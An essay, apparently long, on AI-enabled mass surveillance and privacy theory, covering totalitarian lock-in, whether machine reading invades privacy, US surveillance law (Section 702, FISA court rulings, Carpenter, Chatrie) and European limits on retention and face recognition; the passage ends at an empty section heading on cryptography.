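The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), argues that their main internal weakness was succession, because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less committed to total control. The existence of freer and richer countries also undermined them. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals, and technology might help it choose loyal successors or keep one leader alive for longer. Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that such a government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

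Later work on "lock-in", a state of affairs that nobody can afterwards change, gives AI a larger role. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime with AI as capable as humans could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and have AI systems pursue them indefinitely. Such a regime would not need each generation of officials to share the founder's beliefs.

Surveillance by machine would also free a regime from the labour costs that held back the Stasi, and the regime could read everyone's private messages to find out who was only pretending to be loyal. Brooker quotes a historian's description of such pretence under the Nazis, whose officials made townspeople attend meetings and feign enthusiasm in what was largely a charade that both sides accepted. Friedrich and Brzezinski thought that terror might eventually fade as new generations conformed out of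 habit, and Cegłowski expects a sophisticated system to nudge people instead of punishing them, so such a regime might look mild and even be popular.

But surveillance cannot prevent defeat in war or fix a failing economy, and it can make quarrels among leaders more dangerous. Arendt notes that secret services have always threatened members of their own governments simply by possessing secret information. Surveillance alone may also not be enough to preserve a tyranny. After Stalin died, the Soviet Union kept its secret police, but terror declined because the new leaders chose to rule differently.

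Permanent totalitarianism would therefore require several things to go wrong together, and nobody can put a reliable probability on it. It still deserves more weight than an ordinary policy failure because it might be impossible to correct. Of the three charges against mass collection, the most convincing is that it would help a future tyranny, although this claim rests on reasoning and a few historical cases rather than measurement.

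### The value of an unrecorded life

All of these arguments are about what somebody might do with the data, but Cegłowski (2019), in *The New Wilderness*, objects to the recording itself. He uses "ambient privacy" for the idea that everyday dealings between people should stay out of reach of monitoring and that their small details should be forgotten. Until recently nobody had to protect this, because recording a conversation took special effort.

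Ambient privacy is a property of the surroundings, so individuals can't preserve it by refusing consent. Someone who gives up their phone still walks past the cameras. Cegłowski compares ambient privacy to wilderness, which early Americans saw no reason to protect until it began to disappear. Ben-Shahar also borrows from environmental law, writing of "data pollution", but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. He wants regulators to worry less about individual privacy and to weigh data's harms to society against its benefits.

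Cegłowski suspects that a democracy needs some unmonitored conversation before its citizens can reach agreement. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, an essay by Schneier and Penney on Schneier on Security (2026), argues that changes like the legalisation of same-sex relationships and marijuana would have been impossible if AI had caught every offence. Both were first illegal and widely condemned, then accepted but still illegal, and finally legal. People had to break the law for decades before others changed their minds.

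"Impossible" is too strong. If the police had fined every marijuana smoker, this would have affected so many voters that legislators might have changed the law sooner. The argument works much better for same-sex relationships, because a small and despised minority could not have frightened legislators in the same way and needed places where the police weren't looking.

Simon doubts that being left alone is so good for people. He cites Jane Jacobs's observation that the eyes of strangers on a busy street make people feel safe enough to try new things, and notes that Mr Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice* improves only after he loses control of what others think of him. He worries that a preoccupation with privacy can become a "pursuit of loneliness". Arendt also feared loneliness, but in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2016) she says that totalitarian rule is based on it and destroys private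 life as well. The two views can be reconciled, because people on Jacobs's street can see who is watching them, and the watchers soon forget most of what they saw, whereas a government database keeps its records and people can't see who is looking at them.

### When would each theory accept mass collection?

Suppose a state photographs every number plate on its main roads and keeps the pictures for 30 days to catch kidnappers and terrorists. A liberal who cares about interference could accept this if it prevented more violence and coercion than it caused through wrongful stops, abuse and fear. That judgment would depend heavily on how much the pictures helped the police.

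A republican would look first at who controls the pictures. Skinner says at one point that freedom is guaranteed only where there is no surveillance, but he also concedes that security may require some. In that case, he would want the public to know in advance which activities the state watches, why, and what the penalties are. The bodies doing the watching would have to answer to Parliament and not only to ministers. Non-domination would also imply that a driver needs some way to challenge a search, and that the government should not be able to extend how long it keeps the pictures from 30 days to 30 years on its own authority.

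Under Friedrich and Brzezinski's theory, the cameras would not be totalitarian as long as rival parties, independent media and a market economy survived. Under Arendt's theory, the danger would come when the police stopped using the pictures to investigate what people had done and began using them to round up a category of people.

Cegłowski's objection is the hardest to satisfy, because rules about who can access the data don't stop people's journeys from being recorded. But he does recommend strict time limits on stored data, and a system confined to main roads would leave much of daily life unrecorded. Cameras on every street and a permanent archive would intrude far more, and would also be very hard to defend on republican grounds, because the checks would have to survive every future government for as long as the archive existed.

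## Is privacy lost when only a machine reads the data?

Most objections to mass surveillance assume that an official might read the data. It is less obvious that anyone loses privacy when software reads everything and people see almost none of it.

### Posner's argument

In December 2005 Americans had just learned that the NSA was intercepting citizens' communications outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The federal appeals judge Richard Posner (2005), in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, argued that collecting and processing data by machine cannot in itself invade privacy. Computers first search the messages for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter to an intelligence officer, and most messages go no further. The argument runs like this:

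1. A person loses privacy only when a sentient being, meaning one with experiences, learns something about them.
2. A computer is not a sentient being.
3. Therefore nobody loses privacy merely because a computer collects and sifts their messages.

Posner never states the claim about sentient beings in general terms, but his conclusion depends on it. He adds that sifting protects privacy because it keeps most messages away from officers. This is true only compared with officers reading every message, which they could never have done.

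The argument covers only the machine's sifting. In a later article, which the journalist Cathy Young (2006) quoted, Posner accepted that the Act limits an officer who wants to scrutinise a flagged conversation, but he thought those limits too strict. He saw only one good reason to keep officers away from flagged messages, which was the fear that they would use them to blackmail or intimidate political enemies. He considered this unlikely because the American government leaks so much. But leaks come from people, so the automation he welcomes makes leaks a weaker safeguard.

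In *Posner forgets himself*, published the same day, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2005) agreed that computers are not sentient but disputed Posner's conclusion. Posner had treated the move from foreign to domestic spying as evidence of gaps in the country's defences, while Healy attributed it to officials who wanted to watch everyone because they could.

### One mailbox, three accounts of privacy

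Suppose an agency copies Anna's mailbox, which contains an email to her psychotherapist. A program searches the mailbox for signs of terrorism and finds none, and no person ever opens it.

On the access account, Anna loses privacy only when someone learns something private about her. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends this view with the case of a diary left in a café. The owner returns half an hour later and finds it on the table of a stranger, who says she picked it up for safekeeping and never opened it. Macnish argues that the owner lost control of the diary but no privacy.

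On the control account, Anna loses privacy once she can no longer decide who learns what is in her mailbox. Julie Inness, whom Macnish criticises, imagines a woman who pulls her friend into a closet because somebody is trying to overhear them. The eavesdropper hears nothing, but Inness thinks he has invaded their privacy by making them hide.

In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, Menges (2020) distinguishes two kinds of control. Leeway control is the ability to decide whether or not other people learn something. Source control requires less. Roughly, Anna has it if her information reaches other people only when she knowingly and willingly shares it. Menges thinks privacy consists of source control. The agency's copy takes away Anna's leeway control, because she cannot stop an officer from opening it. But until an officer does, she can still be the one who reveals that she wrote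 to a psychotherapist.

| What happens to the email | Access account | Leeway control | Source control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency copies the mailbox | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| A program scans it and nobody opens it | No loss, unless a program counts as someone | Already lost | No loss, unless a program counts as someone |
| An officer reads it | Loss | Already lost | Loss |
| With no agency involved, Anna shows it to a friend | Loss | No loss | No loss |

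Macnish accepts that Anna gives up some privacy to her friend, but thinks the intimacy she gains can be worth more. Menges finds it very counter-intuitive to call this a loss at all. But they agree about the NSA. Neither thinks it diminished people's privacy merely by holding their data, and both think holding the data may still have been wrong.

Neither account settles whether a program can count as someone. Macnish assumes that whoever reads the data is human. He concedes at the end of the paper that if access by software also counts, the agencies violated privacy on a vast scale, because their programs presumably searched everything they collected. Menges writes of information reaching another "agent", meaning somebody who acts, and treats machine analysis as a way for such an agent to gain power.

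### Why a dog's sniff is not a search

American courts have faced a similar question about police dogs. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police usually need a warrant or specific grounds to conduct a search, but they need neither for something that does not count as a search.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), a case about a traveller's luggage, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a sniff by a trained drug dog is not a search, because nobody has to open the bag and the dog's reaction discloses only whether it contains drugs. The Court applied the same reasoning to a car in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). Police had stopped a driver for speeding, a dog alerted them to marijuana in the trunk, and the driver received a 12-year prison sentence. The Court ruled that a test revealing only contraband, which nobody may lawfully possess, compromises no legitimate privacy interest.

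A bomb-sniffing dog shows the appeal of this model. Without one, a guard can either open a bag and see everything in it or leave it closed and learn nothing. The dog tells the guard whether the bag contains explosives. Software has done something similar at airports. Early body scanners showed staff detailed images of passengers' bodies, but later software replaced these with a cartoon outline that marks only suspicious objects.

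A note in the Harvard Law Review, *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), proposes a "crime-sniffing algorithm" that would meet four conditions:

- The government obtained the data lawfully.
- The program reports only illegal activity.
- Nobody sees private information until the program has established probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime.
- The program rarely flags innocent people.

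An officer would then receive an anonymised summary and need a warrant to see more. The proposal excludes the content of emails, so Anna's mailbox would be off limits. Police can also obtain less data without a warrant than they could in 2014. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they acquire a phone's location history from Google.

In that case, police looking for a robber asked about phones within 150 metres of a credit union, and Google eventually identified three users. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) reports that Chatrie's lawyers objected that Google had to go through the data of millions of people to find them. The justices left the validity of the warrant to the lower courts. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2026) argues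 that the size of a search should depend on the information the scan exposes to human observation, expressly or by implication, rather than on the amount of data scanned.

The dog-sniff model is dangerous partly because a sniff requires no suspicion, so the police could apply it to everyone. It also doesn't protect people whose private lives are illegal. When American states banned gay sex, a program that reported only crimes would have reported gay couples.

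Most plots also lack a sign that points only to crime, as the smell of heroin does. A program that compares attachments with known child-abuse images is fairly similar to a drug dog, because nobody may lawfully share those images. But one that looks for terrorists has to interpret lawful behaviour. The Harvard note gives the example of a farmer who buys fertiliser and a large truck and emails an uncle in Lebanon. Before working out that the farmer is harmless, an officer learns the farmer's religion and finds out about an affair.

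### What if the dog makes mistakes?

Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited court cases in which dogs had error rates of up to 38%, according to the magazine Reason, and tests in which they gave false alarms 12.5 to 60% of the time.

Suppose police walk a dog past 1,000 cars, ten of which contain drugs. The dog detects nine of the ten but also alerts to 12.5% of the others. Officers open 133 trunks and find drugs in nine of them. The other 124 drivers have had a stranger go through their belongings for nothing.

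FindLaw replies that a dog's fallibility is logically irrelevant to whether the sniff is a search. This is right about the sniff itself, because an innocent driver's belongings stay hidden until an officer opens the trunk. But the alert allows the officer to open it, so a rule based on the sniff alone leaves out the main intrusion on innocent people. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court treated a dog's reliability as important to whether its alert justifies a search.

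The same applies to scanning mailboxes. If officers opened every mailbox flagged by the detector in the base-rate example, they would read the private messages of about 300,000 innocent people. A program can therefore cause a very large loss of privacy even if its scanning alone causes none.

### What changes when the reader is a language model

The computers in Posner's article looked for names and numbers. Google used to scan Gmail messages to choose advertisements, and Schneier writes in *AI and Mass Spying* that it almost certainly stopped because the keywords it collected were so poor. Unlike these earlier systems, a language model can work out what the messages mean.

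A drug dog gives a yes-or-no answer to one question, while a model could write a page about Anna's marriage. Limiting the model to yes or no would help less than it seems, because the operator can change the question by typing a sentence, whereas the dog reacts only to the smells it has learned. If an officer asks for everyone who has written to a psychotherapist, Anna's name on the list reveals her secret even if nobody has read her messages. Kerr's test would cover this, since it includes what a result implies. Answers can also be combined, and 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one person from a million.

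A model can also infer things that Anna never wrote down. The Harvard note gives the example of a brothel above a grocery store, where a program might first estimate people's sexual orientation to tell the brothel's customers from the shoppers. The note treats such intermediate guesses as less important as long as no human sees them before the program has established probable cause. Hiding the guess might protect a man's privacy, but it would not make the result fair, because he still suffers the consequences if the guess makes the program more likely to flag him.

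An AI agent can also act on what it reads, which makes it harder to say that nobody has gained access to her emails. People guard their secrets largely because anyone who learns a secret can treat its owner differently, and the agent can do that too. It therefore makes sense to extend the access account to any system that understands what it reads and uses it to decide how to treat someone. This would include a language model that decided who could board a plane, but not a keyword filter.

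### Would it matter if the model had experiences?

Drug dogs are a problem for Posner's argument because they are sentient. The Harvard note points out that a drug dog inevitably smells private things, and that a trainer could teach it to recognise a mistress's perfume. If privacy depended on sentience, courts should worry more about dogs than about computers, yet they allow the sniff because the dog reports only the drugs. A sentient being can also handle a secret without learning it, as a clerk does when she copies letters in a language she cannot read.

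Suppose two language models read Anna's mailbox, write identical reports and keep identical records, but only one of them is conscious. Her risk of arrest, blackmail or exposure is the same with both. The only difference is that the conscious model may be somebody who knows about her therapy.

In one version of Macnish's café example, the stranger reads the diary out of curiosity, tells nobody and does nothing with what she learns. The owner has lost privacy but suffers no further harm. Anna might lose privacy in the same way if the model were conscious, and many people would mind this for the same reason they would mind a silent voyeur. But nobody has a reliable test for whether a model has experiences, so consciousness would be a poor basis for a surveillance law.

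### Later exposure and automated decisions

Even if the scan itself takes no privacy from Anna, the agency's copy creates a risk that she will lose it later. Macnish analyses the risk by asking who decides, who benefits and who bears the harm. While Anna controls her mailbox, she does all three, so she has good reason to be careful. Once the agency has a copy, it can decide to open her emails and benefit from what it finds, while she bears the harm. Macnish compares people in the agency's position to the bankers who gambled with other people's money before the 2008 financial crisis. Immediate deletion would remove most of this risk, if the agency could prove that the system keeps nothing.

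Anna can also suffer harm when nobody has read anything. In another version of the café story, the stranger never opens the diary but guesses from the owner's face that it contains a scandal. She pretends to have read it and demands £100,000. The owner has lost no privacy but still faces blackmail. An official could bluff Anna in the same way because she knows that the agency has her emails. Republican political theorists would add that she is already less free if nothing prevents him from doing so.

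The machine's decision can cause a different kind of harm. Suppose the program misclassifies Anna's emails about ending her treatment as a threat and cancels her passport. She is harmed because she cannot travel, whether or not anyone saw her messages. To correct the mistake, she needs someone with the authority to overrule the program, and that person would probably have to read the emails.

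## Do legal limits on collecting, keeping and searching data still work when AI does the reading?

Most legal limits on surveillance regulate what human analysts do, such as typing a name into a database, reading a message or writing down a reason to keep it. A language model can do much of the same work without taking the step the rule covers. American foreign intelligence law is a good test because it allows a great deal of warrantless collection, then relies on rules about keeping, naming and searching to protect Americans.

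### Section 702 and Executive Order 12333

Section 702 requires American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners the government targets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court oversees the programme but does not approve individual targets. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, the court reviews each agency's procedures once a year, and an NSA analyst then decides whether a person is foreign, abroad and a reasonable source of intelligence. If the analyst cannot tell the person's nationality, the person counts as foreign under the rules.

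The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Nobody outside the agencies knows how many Americans' messages it collects incidentally, because the NSA has refused to estimate the number. If each target had written to three Americans, with no overlap between targets, the total would be about a million.

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* warns that AI could help the NSA pick many more targets, which would bring in data on many more Americans. The public might never find out. That would remove a check on the agency, because the amount of data it held on Americans helped to end both the phone-records programme and "abouts" collection, in which it took messages that merely mentioned a target.

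Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers collection outside the United States and allows agencies to collect in bulk without choosing a target. In one programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas, which would have included calls by American tourists, and kept the recordings for 30 days. No court supervises collection under the order, and Congress rarely debates it. The order's rules on keeping and searching data resemble those for Section 702 but are generally weaker.

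### The five-year limit on keeping data

Agencies normally have to delete information about Americans after five years. They can keep it longer if a senior official determines in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need.

This limit used to work better because agencies were short of staff. Analysts could not read most of what the agencies collected, so nobody had a reason to keep it. A language model could read all of it and draft a reason for keeping each message. The senior official would still have to sign, but if the model drafted 10,000 reasons a day, checking each for ten seconds would take almost 28 hours. Just Security adds that analysts may keep more material anyway, in the hope that a model will later find a connection they missed.

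No agency has disclosed using a model in this way, so this is a prediction. A model could instead delete family news and medical details within days, rather than leaving them in a database for five years. But officials have little incentive to use it that way, because deleting a message that later turned out to matter could lead to an inquiry.

Congress could limit how many exemptions an official may sign, or have auditors check a random sample of the reasons given for them. A deletion rule would also have to cover whatever the model produced from the messages, because deleting Anna's email to her psychotherapist achieves little if a summary of it stays in her file.

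### Masked names

When an agency circulates an intelligence report that mentions an American, it usually replaces the name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the reader needs to know and keeps a record of the request.

Suppose a report describes USP1 as a children's doctor in Toledo who runs a charity for Syrian refugees. A language model could identify the doctor from these details, much as models did in the re-identification experiments. Nobody would have requested the name, so there might be no record that anyone had learned it. Just Security points out that the model's guess could influence which databases an analyst searches next, or end up in an FBI investigation or an immigration case.

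A determined analyst could always have found the doctor with a web search, but that took effort and was plainly a way round the rules. A model might identify everyone in a thousand reports while doing an ordinary analysis task. It might also name the wrong doctor, and an analyst who relies on it instead of formally requesting the name from the agency that holds it may never learn of the mistake.

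An agency could treat any such guess as an unmasking and record it, if its software logs what the model infers. Removing more details from the reports would protect people better but make the reports less useful.

### Searches that name nobody

Before searching raw Section 702 data, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad and record facts that justify the search. FBI staff searching for an American by name, email address or another identifier also need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, and the search goes into the yearly count.

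These further rules apply only when someone enters an identifier. If an analyst asks a language model who is organising a protest, it could identify an American whose name nobody had typed. Just Security argues that a model can in effect bypass the limits on searching for particular Americans by reading all Americans' messages.

The general rules would still apply, so an analyst could not lawfully ask the question just because they disliked the protesters. But suspecting that a foreign group was funding the protest might give the analyst the purpose the rules require. The FBI also broke these rules when searches were easier to trace. The surveillance court called its violations "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people arrested during protests.

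The court has already considered some automated tools. In 2023 it let the NSA exclude "processing" from its definition of a search. Processing includes any action a machine starts to identify, label or organise messages, as long as the machine neither shows them to a person nor uses them itself. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that analyses data as it arrives but returns results only when an analyst runs a search that follows the rules. The agencies have kept the technical details secret, but according to the Texas note, the CIA system probably resembles a search engine with a language model built in.

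The court therefore accepts that a machine may read everything, but applies the search rules once a person sees the result or the machine acts on it. Its example of a harmful action was an algorithm putting an American on a no-fly list on its own. The note infers that a human must start every search, because the rules require a factual justification before a search and a current AI system probably could not give one without first looking at the protected data.

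This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it leaves a gap. Suppose software labels every message with the writer's probable politics, religion and health. Under the NSA's definition, the labelling might count as mere processing. An analyst who later had a good reason to look up one person would get a profile instead of just emails. The search rules would treat both results alike, although the profile reveals far more.

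### The court's objection to filtering tools

Much simpler software has already caused this kind of problem. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected to tools that analysts use to filter search results. The ruling is still secret, and the public knows about it mainly from press reports.

An analyst might search for a foreign target and get 5,000 messages. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that the FBI's tools then let it choose from a list of the people in contact with the target, including Americans, and see one American's messages without making a new search for that person. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court found that narrowing the results this way counts as a search of that American. It ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools but authorised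 another year of collection. The Justice Department reportedly appealed, and no outcome is public.

The FBI had known about the problem for some time. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* reports that the Justice Department told the court in February 2025 that the FBI had not properly counted searches made with a tool called the "participants filter". The FBI switched the tool off the next month and later restored a modified version.

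The government says compliance is now excellent. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. In a March 2026 fact sheet, the government said 98.9% of searches followed the rules, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the rate is over 99%. The Justice Department's inspector general found a similar rate, 98.6%, for the year to April 2025, but also found that the FBI's audit office was short of staff. The inspector general could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

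These percentages cover only the searches that the FBI recorded. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that both the audits and the yearly count left out filter searches. If 98.9% of 7,413 recorded searches followed the rules, but another 1,000 filter searches did not, the true rate would be about 87%. I made up the figure of 1,000 because nobody outside the government knows the real one. Much of the fall since 2022 is probably real because it is so large, but the official figures cannot show how much.

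By law, the government had to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions by 13 September 2026. In early December, it was asking Congress to renew the programme but still had not published the ruling.

One encouraging part of the ruling is that the court reportedly looked at what the analyst ended up seeing instead of what the analyst had typed. The same test would cover a language model that picked out one American's messages. Goitein wants Congress to pass a similar rule, under which a "query" would include any search for an American's information, however the software retrieves it. But a definition cannot help if the software keeps no record of what it did, and a language model can narrow results in many more ways than a filter can.

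### Would a warrant requirement solve the problem?

The reform with the most support in Congress would require officials to get a warrant before looking at Americans' messages. The main court case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident arrested in 2011 who pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. He learned only later that some of the evidence came from surveillance under Section 702.

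The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court accepted the collection of Hasbajrami's emails because the government had lawfully targeted the foreigners he wrote to, but treated the FBI's later searches for information about him as a separate matter. A district court then ruled that such searches normally need a warrant. The FBI had searched over many months, so the judge saw no emergency that justified skipping one. But the judge let the government keep the evidence because the agents had followed the rules in force at the time. The surveillance court had taken the opposite view on warrants in 2024, and Hasbajrami's case was on appeal again in March 2026.

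The government's best argument against requiring a warrant is that officials often search for an American at the start of an inquiry, to find out whether there is a threat, when they may not yet have enough evidence for a warrant. Supporters of a warrant requirement would allow exceptions for emergencies. Wyden (2026), the longest-serving member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in a letter to colleagues that he had never heard a convincing national security argument against the requirement.

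AI makes the wording of such a law very important. If officials needed a warrant only to search for an American's name or email address, they could avoid the requirement by asking a model a question that named nobody. Wyden's proposal would be harder to avoid because it would require a warrant to access Americans' communications. Even then, Congress would have to say whether reading a model's summary of a message counts as accessing the message.

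### Carpenter, Chatrie and the data market

The Fourth Amendment protects phone location records more strongly than many other records that companies hold. Courts long held that people lose their constitutional privacy in information they hand to a third party, such as a bank or a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend this rule to phone location records. The FBI had obtained 127 days of these records for a robbery suspect without a warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining even seven days of them is a search and generally requires a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that phone owners have no real choice about whether their location is recorded, and that the records reveal their private lives in detail.

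In *Chatrie*, the June 2026 case about Google's location data, the Court extended this reasoning to location records covering short periods. As Just Security explains, even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

In both cases, the government forced a company to hand over records. Federal agencies take the view that they don't need a warrant if they buy the data instead. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, who sell them. In 2020 journalists reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

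Agencies can argue that it would be strange to forbid them to buy data that an advertiser or a foreign spy can buy. This is a good reason to restrict data brokers, but it doesn't justify exempting the government, which, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court protected location records because they reveal so much about people, and buying the records doesn't change what they reveal.

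Language models make purchased data more useful, because they can link the records and answer questions about them in plain English. A 2024 policy calls for intelligence agencies to take extra care with "sensitive" commercial data but does not classify location data as sensitive. Each agency decides whether it is and which protections to apply.

### What officials mean by "mass domestic surveillance"

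In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the contracts needed no extra restriction on mass surveillance of Americans, because the law and Pentagon policy already forbid it. OpenAI has said its deal bans mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic had insisted on its own restrictions and lost its place as a supplier in the dispute that followed.

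The reassurance means much less given what officials exclude. They do not count purchases of commercial data, because nobody forces the seller to hand it over, or Section 702 and Order 12333, because those programmes do not target Americans.

Suppose the Pentagon bought the location records of 50 million American phones and used an AI model to list everyone who attended two particular protests. Most people would call this mass domestic surveillance. Under the government's interpretation, it could be lawful analysis of commercial data. A contract that banned only "mass domestic surveillance" might therefore not forbid it, though other rules might, such as limits on what military intelligence may investigate.

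The official definition rests on a real difference between choosing a foreign target and recording everybody, and Section 702 collects far less about most Americans than the phone-records programme did. But that difference concerns collection, so it does not justify leaving later searches for Americans out of the definition, and it does not apply to purchased data about people nobody has targeted. A useful ban would therefore list the data and uses it covers, such as tracking Americans' movements with bought location records, instead of relying on a phrase that each side can read differently.

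### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection has continued because the law allows it until the court's yearly approval runs out, which the Brennan Center calculates will happen on 17 March 2027. Companies still have to hand over data until then. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Clayton still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began refusing to hand over data.

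The House had passed a longer renewal in April, by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have extended Section 702 to April 2029, required monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American, and set criminal penalties for deliberately breaking the search rules. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress arrived. Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said the only way to renew it in 2026 was to attach it to a larger bill. The obvious candidate was the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. More than two dozen civil liberties groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill at the start of December, according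 to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, and Congress had not renewed Section 702.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which includes a warrant requirement for Americans' communications, has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it may have a better chance. Representative Jim Himes, who supports the Section 702 programme and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, has warned that "a very different 702" would emerge from that Congress.

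If Congress does not renew the law by March, the government would have to seek individual court orders to collect foreigners' messages from American companies. Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333 would continue, under weaker rules and without court oversight.

None of the House bill's main reforms deals with AI. Just Security wants Congress to make agencies show that the limits on retention, masking and searching still work when language models read the data. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls this "lip service". More detailed safeguards were due in September, but the government had apparently not published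 them by early December.

### European limits on retention, interception and face recognition

European courts have been more willing to restrict the collection and storage of data. A 2006 European Union directive made phone and internet companies keep metadata about all their customers for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down. The directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to serious crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the records.

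In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court ruled that governments cannot make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. They can do so for a limited time if the country faces a serious threat to its national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, but a court or independent body must be able to review the decision. Governments may also order narrower retention, for example in places with a high risk of serious crime.

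In the same judgment, the Court treated software analysis of everyone's metadata as a serious interference, whether or not anyone later looks at the results, and allowed it only under a comparable national security threat. A human must also re-examine each match before the authorities act against the person. The Court goes further than the American surveillance court, which treats machine processing as a minor intrusion until somebody sees or uses the result.

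European law required authorities to screen air passengers against criteria fixed in advance. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice said that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human review. The Court also worried that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged someone, which would make the decision hard to challenge. A language model that does not change during use might satisfy the requirement for fixed criteria, but its decisions would still be hard to explain.

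The Court of Justice also loosened its position in 2024, when its second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment allowed general retention of IP addresses even for minor offences such as copyright infringement. Companies must store these addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can combine the two into a picture of a person's life. AI that links scattered records makes this separation more important, but it also increases the incentive to break it.

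The Court of Justice's retention rules apply when a government makes companies keep or hand over data. When an intelligence agency taps a cable itself, the main European limit comes from the European Court of Human Rights, whose *Big Brother Watch* judgment allowed bulk interception with safeguards. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and others must supervise it and review it afterwards. Britain fell short because a minister had approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search term analysts would use, and analysts could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

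The last of these safeguards has the same weakness as the American search rules. It works when an analyst enters somebody's email address, but a model could find the same person from a description. Independent authorisation at the start should remain more effective, because a judge can ask in advance which questions the agency will put to the model. The Strasbourg court also protects people of any nationality, whereas the American warrant proposals would protect only Americans and permanent residents.

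The European Union's AI Act regulates some of the technology directly. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses. A court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

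The ban covers only live identification. Police can record a crowd and search the footage later under looser rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027. Someone deciding whether to attend a protest may see little difference between being recognised immediately and being recognised the next day. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, so it does not restrict an intelligence agency that runs a language model over intercepted messages.

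## Can cryptography find a suspect without exposing everyone else?

Legal limits mostly restrict how officials use data they can already read. Cryptography could prevent them from reading most of it. An agency would run an agreed search on encrypted records and receive only the answer, so everyone else's privacy would depend less on officials following the rules.

### Why a search collects too much

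To catch a pair of bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI obtained logs from phone towers near three of the banks at the times of the robberies. Only one phone appeared in all three logs, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. To find it, the FBI had collected the numbers of about 150,000 phones, nearly all of which belonged to bystanders.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, calls information "lumpy" because anyone who needs one fact often has to learn many others. To connect calls, a phone company has to know which numbers its customers dial, and the resulting records can reveal an affair or chemotherapy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020), which Garfinkel co-wrote, calls this the bundling problem. Its example is a driving licence shown at the door of a bar. The doorman only needs to know that the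 customer is old enough, but he also sees everything else on the card. The customer can't cut out the date of birth and show only that, because the cut-out piece wouldn't prove their age.

Lumpy information gives honest institutions a reason to collect too much, and it gives dishonest ones an excuse.

### Structured transparency

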